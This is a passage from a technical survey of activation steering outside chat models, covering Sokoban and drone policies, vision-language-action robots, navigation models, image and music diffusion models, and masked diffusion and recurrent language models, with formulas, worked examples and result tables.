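A different approach is possible if the agent works out a route before it moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that solves 97.3% of new levels. Its network has memory and runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

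Linear probes are linear classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. One probe uses the 32 activations at a square to predict whether the agent will step onto that square later and, if so, from which direction. Another uses them to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Both were far more accurate than probes that read the board itself, so the network must compute much of this information.

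For each possible answer k, such as "left" or "never", a probe computes a score w_k · g from the activation g. The researchers used w_k as a steering vector and added it at the chosen square:

g' = g + w_k

To test this, they designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates on 200 levels of each type, most of which were rotations and reflections of 25 designs.

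| Layer steered | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent followed the altered plan in most levels, although boxes were harder to redirect. Random vectors of the same length as the real ones had effects on the agent's route that varied greatly from one set to another. Disturbing the squares on the short route is probably sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it.

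Steering could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the agent always blocked a corridor with its first push unless the researchers made it wait a few steps, which gave the network time to extend its plan. Adding the right direction vectors let it solve many of these levels without waiting. The agent still had to work out the remaining moves, which suggests that the vectors change the plan itself.

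Bush and colleagues also steered three other Sokoban networks, including one without memory. In a nine-layer network, the probe for box movements was somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but steering those movements worked much better at layer 6. Refusal in image encoders showed the same mismatch between the best layer for probing and the best layer for steering.

Probes may not be necessary. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network contains a plan from which its actions can be predicted about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then showed that individual channels of that network store the plan, with separate channels for each direction. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases,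 compared with 82.5% for probe vectors. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe vectors. These scores measure single moves, so they are not comparable with the success rates for whole levels.

### Edits that respond to the situation

A fixed vector is poorly suited to behaviour that depends on constantly changing surroundings. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained by reinforcement learning to fly eight simulated drones to their goals, and tried to make two groups of four fly in square formations. Adding a fixed sparse-autoencoder direction, which contains no information about where the other drones are, increased the average formation error from 0.280 to 0.466, and no drone reached its goal safely.

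Their own method trains a second network, also by reinforcement learning, to rescale and shift selected sparse-autoencoder features at every step. It reduced the error to 0.086, with 98.5% of flights free of collisions. Fine-tuning with the same reward and the same amount of training reached an error of 0.199, with 93.5% of flights free of collisions. Editing activations can therefore control a policy closely, but the second network is a trained controller, so the method lacks much of the simplicity of a steering vector.

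### Pairs, probes and gradients

The three ways of finding a direction all avoid confusing position with intention, but they need different things and give different kinds of control.

| Source of the direction | What the researcher needs | What the vector controls |
|---|---|---|
| Paired observations | A visible feature that can be changed on its own | The response to that feature, often only at one place |
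| Probes | Records of later behaviour, and a network that stores its plan | The planned move at a chosen square |
| Gradients | A reward for the new behaviour, and runs that include better and worse actions | How often the agent takes the rewarded kind of action |

Probes give the most precise control, but the researcher has to choose the new route and specify which squares to edit. With gradients, the researcher only has to score the results. But the gradient method averages over many situations, and the resulting vector can push the agent the wrong way in some of them, as it did in the corner of the gridworld.

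These experiments cover few agents, most of them small and specialised: 15 maze networks of one design, the gridworld policy, at least five Sokoban networks, Leela, three versions of Maia, four football teams and policies for flying drones. Maia learned from human games, so it is not strictly a reinforcement-learning agent. One of the drone papers, *Latent Activation Editing* (2025), aims to prevent collisions by replacing activations flagged as unsafe. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man, but did not report steering it.

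The precise control in Sokoban also depends on a network that keeps a separate set of activations for each square. Bush and colleagues expect that many other agents, such as those that control simulated bodies, lack this layout. A probe would then have to read a whole layer at once, and a researcher could not change one part of the plan by editing the activations in one place.

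## Can steering vectors control robots?

Many recent robot policies contain a language model, which may already have directions for words such as "fast" or "up". A vision-language-action model, for example, is a vision-language model that developers have trained further to imitate recorded robot movements.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

The model receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and, in some models, the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs the robot's next movement. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main designs.

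OpenVLA and π0-FAST represent robot actions as tokens, as language models do with words. OpenVLA uses seven tokens for each action, one for each quantity, such as the hand's upward movement or the state of the gripper. Each token represents one of 256 intervals in that quantity's range. If the quantity ranges from −1 to 1, each interval is about 0.008 wide.

π0 and π0.5 have a separate action module, called the action expert, which uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It starts with random numbers in place of the next few actions. At each of about ten steps, it predicts how these numbers should change, and the program moves them a little way in that direction until they form a smooth movement. The action expert draws on the layers of the vision-language part through attention. A steering vector in the vision-language part therefore affects the movement only indirectly, while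 one in the action expert acts on the movement as it forms.

### Reading neurons through the vocabulary

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, took their directions from the model's weights, so they needed no contrasting examples. Each transformer block contains a feed-forward layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = a₁(x) w₁ + a₂(x) w₂ + …

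The activation aᵢ(x) of neuron i depends on the input, but its value vector wᵢ is fixed. A value vector has the same format as the model's final activation, so the output layer can turn it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One value vector in π0-FAST gives high scores to "fast", "FAST" and "quickly", which suggests that its neuron is related to speed.

Training the model to output only actions could have erased these meanings. To check, the researchers looked at ten random value vectors per layer in π0 and in the vision-language model it came from. Similar proportions of the vectors in the two models had a recognisable theme among their top tokens.

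To steer, they chose a group of neurons with a common theme and set all their activations to a fixed value α. For each neuron i, this adds (α − aᵢ(x)) wᵢ to the layer's output. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 and α is 10, the edit adds 9.5 times its value vector.

The first test used OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Increasing the activation of "fast" neurons moved the hand 27.7% further on average than doing the same to "slow" ones, and 148.5% further in the best configuration. The standardised effect size ranged from −0.09, a slight effect in the wrong direction, to 1.42, a very large one. The comparison doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the arm up or the "slow" ones slowed it down.

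The hand's movement also depended on the neurons' layer. "Up" neurons from the later half of the model moved the hand by an average of 0.086 along the measured axis, compared with 0.007 for those from the earlier half. The effect size was modest, at 0.38.

The physical tests used a UR5 robot arm and π0-FAST. Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations at different heights and speeds, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. They then set the activations of six neurons per concept to 10. Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and steering the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, but steering the "high" or "fast" neurons gave results much like no steering. Steering random neurons had little effect, and adding the concept word to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

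These results are less precise than the simulated ones. The paper shows them as box plots of ten runs per condition, without effect sizes. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unsteered actions while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show how a slowed robot would complete a task. Three of the six "slow" neurons also had "safe" as their theme, so it is unclear which idea slowed the predicted movements.

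### A failed repetition

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on a Mobile ALOHA robot controlled by π0.5. Red and yellow chips lay on a table, and the instruction was "Approach the chips." The researchers raised six value vectors associated with one colour, then measured how close the arm came to each group of chips.

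The value vectors did not reliably move the arm towards the matching colour over ten runs per condition. The results varied widely and overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction, without steering, had a clearer effect.

This does not directly contradict the UR5 result, because choosing a target is a different task from changing height or speed. The model also differed. In π0.5, value vectors lie in the vision-language part, which affects movement only through the action expert. In the same paper's simulations, switching off single autoencoder features in that part lowered task success by at most 2.8 percentage points on average. But the result shows that a neuron's association with the word "red" is a poor guide to what the robot will do.

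### Features tied to events in a movement

In their own method, Jin and colleagues look for features using movement instead of words. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A program then marked turning points in the hand's path and grouped similar moments, such as grasps or releases, within each task. The program scored each feature by whether its activation spiked or switched at those moments.

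In OpenVLA, the event scores picked out features that the policy needed. Switching off one of the top five event features reduced average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. Switching off features with the highest average activation reduced it only to 63.5%, and switching off random features had no clear effect. In the action expert of π0.5, switching off a top feature from any of the rankings usually reduced success to almost zero, so the event scores gave no advantage.

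A robot may need a feature to complete a task, but changing that feature may not be a useful way to control the robot. To look for features that could control it, the researchers scaled individual features in the action expert and measured how high the arm lifted a bowl. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised the lift by 6.1 cm in one task, and scaling another raised it by 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot completed all 50 of these runs. But these two features were the best of 12 tried, and the one that produced the 6.1 cm increase came from the random comparison group.

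On the physical robot, suppressing selected features in the action expert's last layer left the arm farther from the colour named in the instruction. The features therefore affected how well the robot followed the instruction, but they did not reliably control which colour it approached. The researchers kept the edits small because strong ones can cause large, unsafe arm movements.

### Learning the direction from measured behaviour

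Buurmeijer and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a property of the robot's behaviour, such as how high it will lift an object or which object it will pick up. The probe reads the average activation x over all tokens in a layer of the vision-language part:

y = W · x + b

The user specifies an acceptable range for y. If the prediction falls below the minimum, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it back to that minimum:

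u = (y_min − y) W / (W · W)

For example, let W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), so that y = 7. If the minimum is 12, the controller adds (0.6, 0.8), and the new activation (1.6, 1.8) gives a prediction of exactly 12. A similar formula handles predictions that are too high. The controller doesn't change the activation when the prediction is already in range, so it controls both when steering is applied and how strong it is.

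The table compares this method with value vectors and better instructions, all on π0.5. The wine bottle test used 100 simulated runs, and each other test used 50 runs on a physical robot.

| Desired behaviour | Unsteered | Instruction | Value vectors | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
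| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Value vectors can affect object choice in π0.5, but not reliably. They also kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of simulated runs but never kept it above 20 cm. Häon and colleagues similarly could make their arm move lower but not higher. Training a probe on the robot's own behaviour gave a much better direction than choosing neurons by their associated words.

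The formula guarantees only that the probe's prediction ends up in range, not that the robot behaves as intended. About a quarter of the steered robots' grasps still went wrong. In the banana and bowl tests, the researchers counted how often the robot picked up the right object, not how often it finished the task. For height limits, clipping the commanded movement also worked well. Steering is more useful for choices such as how to grasp a mug, which are hard to express as a limit on movement.

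### Adjusting the strength while the robot moves

A steering strength that works while the arm crosses open space may be too much when it puts a cup in a microwave. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) therefore kept Häon and colleagues' value vectors but recalculated the strength at every step. This is closed-loop control, since the result of one movement affects the strength for the next.

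Their simpler controller is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. Let eₜ be the difference between the target height or speed and the current one. The strength is

αₜ = 4 eₜ + 0.5 (e₀ + … + eₜ) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The first term responds to the current error, the second to error that persists, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. If the current error is 0.5, the previous one was 0.6 and all the errors so far add up to 3, the strength is 2 + 1.5 − 0.1 = 3.4. The program keeps the result between 0 and 20.

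The second controller is a small network that sets a separate strength for each of ten neurons. Like policy-gradient steering, it is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for both the desired movement and completing the task. Each task needs its own controller.

Without steering, OpenVLA completed 71.4% of the LIBERO tasks. Steering at a fixed strength of 20 reduced this to 27.4% when the goal was greater height and to 1.8% when it was greater speed. With the PID controller, the success rate was 71.0% for height and 72.5% for speed, and with the learned controller it was 73.9% and 76.1%.

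However, the controllers hardly changed the movement. The next table gives the hand's average height in metres for the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Tasks | Unsteered | Fixed strength of 20 | PID controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.832 | 0.723 | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| Goal | 1.056 | 1.041 | 1.058 | 1.062 |
| Object | 0.212 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.211 |
| Spatial | 1.068 | 1.058 | 1.068 | 1.072 |

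Even the fixed strength of 20 lowered the average height, although the aim was to raise it. One likely reason is that the researchers searched for neurons related to six words, including both "up" and "down", and increasing the activation of such a mixture would not obviously lift the arm. Average speed also changed by at most about 0.5 cm/s under either controller.

Babu and colleagues emphasise another measure, which combines how long the hand stays above a threshold height with how far above it the hand is. A failed run can score well on this measure if the hand hovers until time runs out. In a second model, X-VLA, steering at a fixed strength almost quadrupled the score, but average height fell slightly and the success rate dropped from 59% to 25%.

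The best evidence for closed-loop steering comes from simulated pick-and-place tasks based on the BridgeData V2 dataset. The learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. On LIBERO, the controllers mostly avoided harm by barely changing the robot's movement.

### Steering towards success

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* compares activations from successful and failed runs to make a robot succeed more often, rather than to change how high or fast it moves. The method did little to control an agent's route in the gridworld, but it worked much better on robot policies.

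To build the matrix that multiplies the activations, COAST takes each set of runs, subtracts the average activation and computes the covariance matrix R, which describes how the activations vary around that average. It then forms the matrix

C = R (R + k⁻² I)⁻¹

where k is a setting called the aperture. Along a direction in which the activations have variance λ, C multiplies by λ / (λ + k⁻²). This is close to 1 if the variance is large and close to 0 if it is small. C is therefore a soft projection, which shrinks directions by different amounts instead of keeping some and deleting the rest.

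Let C₊ be the matrix for successful runs and C₋ the one for failed runs. The matrix I − C₋ favours directions in which failed runs vary little. COAST combines the two:

C_steer = (C₊⁻¹ + (I − C₋)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A direction gets a high value only if it varies a lot in successful runs and little in failed ones. To steer, COAST mixes this matrix with the identity matrix, which changes nothing:

h' = ((1 − β) I + β C_steer) h

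The example below uses k = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Variance in successes | Variance in failures | C₊ | I − C₋ | C_steer | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

COAST shrinks directions typical of success less than the others, without enlarging any. Because it first subtracts each set's average, it uses only how the activations vary within the sets rather than the difference between their averages.

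The researchers compared COAST with difference-of-means steering on both kinds of policy. The gains are in percentage points. The COAST figures come from applying a single matrix at every denoising or token step.

| Policy | Simulated tasks | Unsteered success | Gain from difference of means | Gain from COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (flow matching) | MetaWorld | 69% | 10 | 25 |
| π0.5 (flow matching) | LIBERO-10 | 43% | 4 | 33 |
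| π0.5 (flow matching) | RoboCasa | 40% | 2 | 15 |
| π0-FAST (action tokens) | MetaWorld | 71% | 0 | 11 |
| π0-FAST (action tokens) | LIBERO-10 | 62% | 10 | 23 |

COAST had the larger gain in every row. Using a separate matrix for each denoising step increased π0.5's gain on LIBERO-10 to 37 points. Fine-tuning π0.5 on the same 15 runs per task made it worse on all three sets of tasks, probably because it overfitted. On a physical robot, COAST raised π0.5's average success on three tasks by about 40 points, with 15 trials per task.

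The MetaWorld and LIBERO tests used partly trained models, because fully trained ones rarely fail there. COAST may have been making up for the missing training. The main comparison also lacks a random matrix that shrinks activations by a similar amount, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right directions.

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a fully trained π0.5 on 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions. They trained linear classifiers to recognise failure from the action expert's activations and used the classifier weights as steering vectors. In each layer, they steered only the action token whose classifier was most accurate, and only at the last denoising step.

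Steering raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2%, while a random direction left it at 44.0%. On two physical tasks, removing a memory module and unplugging a USB connector, success rose from 18% to 38% over 100 trials. Steering added about 2% to the computing time.

Difference of means did almost as well in the same simulated tests, at 62.6%, when the researchers applied it to the tokens chosen by the classifiers. It reached 56.5% with randomly chosen tokens. Its weak results in the COAST comparison may therefore be partly due to where the researchers applied it.

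The classifiers were less useful for deciding which direction to steer. In six of the 15 simulated tasks and both physical ones, the researchers added the classifier weights to the activations, which moves them towards "failure", although subtracting the weights should have helped. One of these tasks improved from 39.3% to 90.0%. A direction can thus be useful for detecting failure without showing how to prevent it. Similarly, autoencoder features in image generators were better at locating objects than at removing them.

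Lei and colleagues suggest that each direction represents a factor that a task can have too much or too little of. Another possible reason is how they labelled the data. They counted a failed run as failing from the moment the hand left the region covered by successful runs, so a classifier could learn where the arm was instead of what the policy was about to do. Difference-of-means steering failed in the gridworld because of the same confusion between position and upcoming action.

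Both studies found that steering can transfer between situations with similar failures. With COAST, a matrix from one task helped another more when the two tasks' failed runs had similar activation patterns, while similarity between successful runs made no clear difference. Lei and colleagues transferred a vector between two versions of a task in which the robot often grasped a bowl badly, and success rose from 62% to 86%. But a vector from a version where the robot confused soup with butter reduced success in one where it confused soup with salad dressing.

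### Making a navigation robot reason

Some robots follow directions in everyday language through a building, such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) steered two models built for this. In one of them, DualVLN, they increased the activity of neurons associated with "forward" and suppressed those associated with "turn". Left turns fell by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%, in a test of just five episodes.

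They had more success with a difference of means in AwareVLN, which sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing an action. It did so for 12% of decisions in simulation with its usual camera, but for 3% with a lower, fisheye camera like the one on the researchers' robot.

To restore reasoning, they built the vector from cases where the model reasoned and cases where it acted directly. They added the vector at one layer when the model produced its first output token. The table shows how often the model then reasoned with the fisheye camera.

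| Steering strength | Mean vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.6% |

The comparison with random vectors shows that the direction mattered. But the vector controls whether the model starts its output with reasoning, which is much closer to steering a chatbot than to controlling movement. This effect alone doesn't show whether the extra reasoning improves navigation.

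In the physical trials, the robot first ran without steering and reached its goal 37.2% of the time. If it committed to a wrong route or got stuck in a loop, a person switched on steering at strength 3. Counting the steered attempts, it succeeded in 74.4% of trials. The percentages correspond to 16 and 32 successes out of 43, so the robot recovered after steering in 16 of the 27 failed runs.

The researchers built the vector entirely from simulated images taken with the ordinary camera, so it carried over to both a new camera and real buildings. But they didn't give the robot a second chance without steering or with a random vector, which would have shown how many runs might have recovered anyway. A person also had to notice the failure, and Makowski and colleagues leave automatic triggering to future work.

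## Which parts of the language-model method carry over, and which have to change?

To steer a language model, a researcher chooses a contrast pair (two sets of examples that differ in one property), a layer, a token position, a strength and a measure of success. Steering other kinds of model requires the same choices in different forms.

| Choice | Language model | Diffusion model | Vision-language model | Policy |
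|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pair | Texts with and without a property | Prompts with and without a concept, from the same starting noise | True and false captions, clean and altered pictures, or text alone | The same scene with one feature changed, or runs with and without a behaviour |
| Layer | Usually a middle layer | h-space or cross-attention in a U-Net, the text stream in Flux | The language decoder or the image encoder | A layer that tracks objects or plans, or a robot's action expert |
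| Token position | The last prompt token, or every token | Image patches or text tokens, at chosen denoising steps | Image tokens, text tokens or both | Squares of a grid, or action tokens |
| Strength | One tuned number | Often set for each patch | Often set for each token or request | Fixed, or recalculated as the agent moves |
| Success | Ratings of the text and a test of general ability | CLIP scores, detectors and FID | Hallucination with recall, or refusal of harmful and harmless requests | The route taken or the task completed |

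Contrast pairs are hardest to use in policies, where averages over runs mix information about an agent's position with information about its next action. In a diffusion model, the hardest choice is often which denoising steps to steer at.

Comparisons across kinds of model are usually indirect, since each group has its own method and tests. Four papers give more direct evidence by running one method on both text and images.

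### Activation transport

Adding a difference of means gives activations the right average but can leave them with the wrong spread. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, therefore fit a separate straight line to each number in a layer:

T(a) = ωa + β

They sort the values that this number takes on the source examples and on the target examples, pair them in order, and find ω and β by least squares. Suppose the values are 1, 2 and 3 for ordinary prompts and 4, 6 and 8 for prompts that ask for a cyberpunk style. The fitted map is 2a + 2, which turns the first set exactly into the second. Adding the difference of means, 4, would give 5, 6 and 7. (The paper's printed formula for ω divides by the squared spread of the target values, but least squares requires that of the source values, as in this example.)

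The steering strength λ mixes the old value with the new one:

a' = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 1 the method applies the whole map, so if the map is accurate, 1 should be the best setting in every model and λ should not need tuning.

The results mostly agree. At λ = 1, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to 0.6% in Gemma 2 and from 5.8% to 1.4% in Llama 3, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. The effect of steering Gemma 2 to write about a chosen concept peaked at a λ of about 1, compared with about 2.5 for a plain difference of means. In a distilled version of SDXL, λ = 1 raised the share of images with the requested style from about 12% to about 95%, and the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. The effect was also strongest at λ = 1 in Flux.1[schnell]. The best strength for ITI-C, a competing method, ranged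 from 2 to 8 on text and was 2 on SDXL and 1 on Flux.

Image generators also tend to draw a pink elephant when the prompt asks for a picture without one. A map from prompts with the elephant to prompts without it made the elephant fade as the steering strength λ increased. ITI-C needed stronger steering to remove the elephant and destroyed the rest of the picture.

To move from text to images, Rodríguez and colleagues averaged over image positions instead of tokens when fitting the map, then applied the map at each position separately. Many text methods read only the last token, which has no counterpart in an image. Two of the text methods they compared against didn't carry over. One produced noisy images. The other builds its vector from a single pair of prompts, and they considered it inapplicable.

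### A feedback controller

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* starts from the difference-of-means version of activation transport. That version works through the layers in order, measuring each layer's difference r(k) with steering already in place at the earlier ones. The controller treats r(k) as an error still to be corrected and computes the vector for layer k as

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

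Ordinary steering has only the first term. If the differences at three successive layers are 4, 2 and 1, and the constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the third layer gets 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (4 + 2) + 0.05 × (1 − 2) = 1.55. The differences are averages over training examples, unlike the errors in Babu and colleagues' robot controller, so the vectors stay the same for every prompt.

The controller's extra terms bring only a small benefit in both kinds of model. The controller left 0.5% of Gemma 2's continuations toxic, compared with 0.7% for the version without the extra terms. For Llama 3 the figures were 0.7% and 1.2%. The variation between runs was about as large as these gains. When applied to Flux's normalisation layers, the controller gave more of a cyberpunk or steampunk style at strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, but the images matched the original prompt slightly less well.

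Their tests also weaken the case for fitting a line to each activation. With the fitted lines, 1.0% of Gemma 2's continuations were toxic, slightly more than with the difference of means, so correcting the spread evidently matters little for toxicity.

### Turning horses into motorcycles

CASteer's reflection can replace one concept with another. If s points from motorcycles to horses, reversing an activation's component along s turns a horse into a motorcycle, but it also turns a motorcycle into a horse.

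*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that projection removal is the smallest change that removes all linear information about a concept, and that reflection is the smallest change that reverses it. Both proofs assume activations with an average of zero, equal variances and no correlations. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so a second method, LEACE-Switch, corrects for their averages and correlations and still works in both directions.

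MidSteer is designed to work in one direction only. For standardised activations and one pair of concepts, its formula reduces to

h' = h + ((c₁ · h) / (c₁ · c₁)) (c₂ − c₁)

where c₁ and c₂ describe how the activations vary with the presence of a horse and of a motorcycle. Let c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1). A horse at (3, 0) moves to (0, 3), and a motorcycle at (0, 3) stays where it is because its score along c₁ is zero. Reflection would have moved that motorcycle to (3, 0). If c₁ and c₂ overlap, MidSteer changes motorcycles too, but only in proportion to the overlap.

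The table shows the test on SDXL. The scores are CLIP similarities to the word "motorcycle", and the last two columns give the FID between steered and unsteered images.

| Method | Score for horse prompts | Score for motorcycle prompts | Change in motorcycle images | Change in cow images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212 | 43 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 208 | 25 |
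| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 13 | 24 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles unchanged when the prompt asked for them. The comparison is slightly unfair to simple steering because the paper defines reflection without clipping. Clipping stops CASteer from editing patches with a negative score, so it might have protected the motorcycles.

Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer and reflection to try to turn toxicity into helpfulness in Llama 2's text. At the highest strength in the main results, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing helpfulness. Reflection raised toxicity slightly, to 0.380, and cut the helpfulness score from 0.117 to 0.029. Reflection worked much better in the corresponding image test, which turned violence into peace, than it had on text. It reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 20.8. MidSteer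 reduced it further, to 6.0, but scored slightly lower than reflection for peace.

The method used the same formula in language models and image generators, but with different layers and activations. In language models, it steered the self-attention layers and used activations from the last token of the prompt. In image generators, it steered the cross-attention layers and used activations from every image patch.

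### A gate for any steering method

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the question of when to steer from the question of how. Their gate, DSAS, is a classifier at each layer that outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for each token or image location. If T is any steering method, the new activation is

h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

The gate is trained on 32 examples of unwanted content and 32 neutral ones. Each training example is the average activation over a whole sentence or image, because nobody has labelled which token makes a sentence toxic.

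The text experiments compared methods at settings that kept the loss of fluency and general knowledge within fixed limits. Adding the gate to difference-of-means steering reduced toxicity from 13.7% to 8.6% in a small Qwen 2.5 model, from 14.2% to 9.8% in a larger one, and from 4.5% to 3.5% in Gemma 2. The gate allows stronger steering on toxic text because it leaves most other text alone.

For images, they used a one-step generator, DMD2, and tried to blur pictures of bananas, castles and four other subjects while keeping other pictures sharp. Without the gate, steering blurred everything. With it, pictures of the chosen subject blurred much more than the others. But the gate was poor at locating the subject within a picture, so steering usually blurred the whole scene instead of just the subject. Training on whole-image averages may be part of the reason, since it never shows the classifier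 which patches contain the subject. But CASteer also averages over patches, and its scores did pick out Snoopy, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

For images, the researchers had to steer the U-Net's normalisation layers instead of attention outputs. They also skipped layers where the classifier was less than 75% accurate, though doing so had not helped with toxicity. They left two text-only gates out of the image test. One depends on the model generating one token after another, and the other cannot use neutral examples.

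In all four papers, the formula for changing an activation carried over unchanged, but the researchers had to choose new layers, positions and measures of success. The image results depend heavily on CLIP scores, which are a poor measure of artefacts like those Cassano and colleagues found by inspecting steered images.

### A music generator

Text-to-music diffusion models remove noise from a sequence of time frames instead of a grid of image patches. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) steers one such model, Ace-Step, with vectors like CASteer's, but averaged over time frames instead of patches.

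The researchers first tested which layers control the music. For example, they generated a piece from a prompt for one kind of voice, but gave a single layer the text information from a prompt for a different kind, and measured how much the voice changed. Two of the 24 cross-attention layers had most of the influence over voices, instruments, tempo, mood and genre.

The main score combines how much the chosen property changes and how much of the original music remains. The table gives averages over nine properties.

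| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, all layers | 0.075 |
| Best method based on prompts | 0.084 |
| Concept Sliders (small trained changes to the weights) | 0.086 |
| Difference of means, two layers | 0.104 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, two layers | 0.118 |

Applying the difference of means at only two layers improved the score by 39% and a second automatic measure by 40%. Steering the other 22 layers had almost no effect, or sometimes moved the music the wrong way. In a listening study, 32 listeners judged the two-layer version the more seamless edit in 47% of comparisons and the all-layer version in 15%, with the rest tied.

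Staniszewski and colleagues note that different kinds of concept tend to depend on different layers in image generators, whereas the same few layers controlled every concept in their music models. A list of good layers to steer therefore doesn't carry over even from one diffusion model to another, but the test for finding them does. The test measures a layer's effect on the output, not how easily a property can be read from that layer.

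### Other kinds of language model

A masked diffusion language model starts with a blank reply and fills in the words over a series of steps. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction largely controls refusal in such models. They computed the direction as a difference of means, using one pass over each prompt without running denoising. They then applied it at every layer, position and step.

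Token position mattered less in the masked diffusion model than in an ordinary language model, where each token can use information only from earlier ones. In ordinary models, researchers usually read the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, since earlier tokens carry no information about the rest of the request. Every token in a masked diffusion model can use information from every other, so the fixed markers before the user's instruction gave a direction that worked about as well as one from the end. Early steps had the most influence, as they did in Flux's text stream.

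Recurrent language models carry a state of fixed size from each token to the next, instead of looking back over all the earlier tokens. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested difference-of-means steering on two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. For comparison, they also steered transformers of similar size, including one with the same pretraining data as Mamba.

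Steering worked in Mamba and RWKV, but its effects were often smaller than in transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the matching transformer. Sycophancy hardly changed in either. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 but more steadily as the steering strength increased. These figures come from whichever layer gave the largest effect, so a layer chosen in advance could have a smaller one.

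Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because the state can be edited as well as the activations. Steering the state worked. In one example, they added a vector for writing in French to RWKV's state at a single token, just before the reply, and the model wrote a story in French. Steering the state and the activations together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects. One likely reason is that editing the activations already changes the state.

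*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) later used a different kind of edit on Mamba. The method looks for a layer that restricts the flow of information and multiplies its activations by 2 or 5, which improved results on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27%. In the smallest Mamba, it selected 668 of the layer's 768 components, so it amplifies most of a layer instead of pushing it towards a concept.

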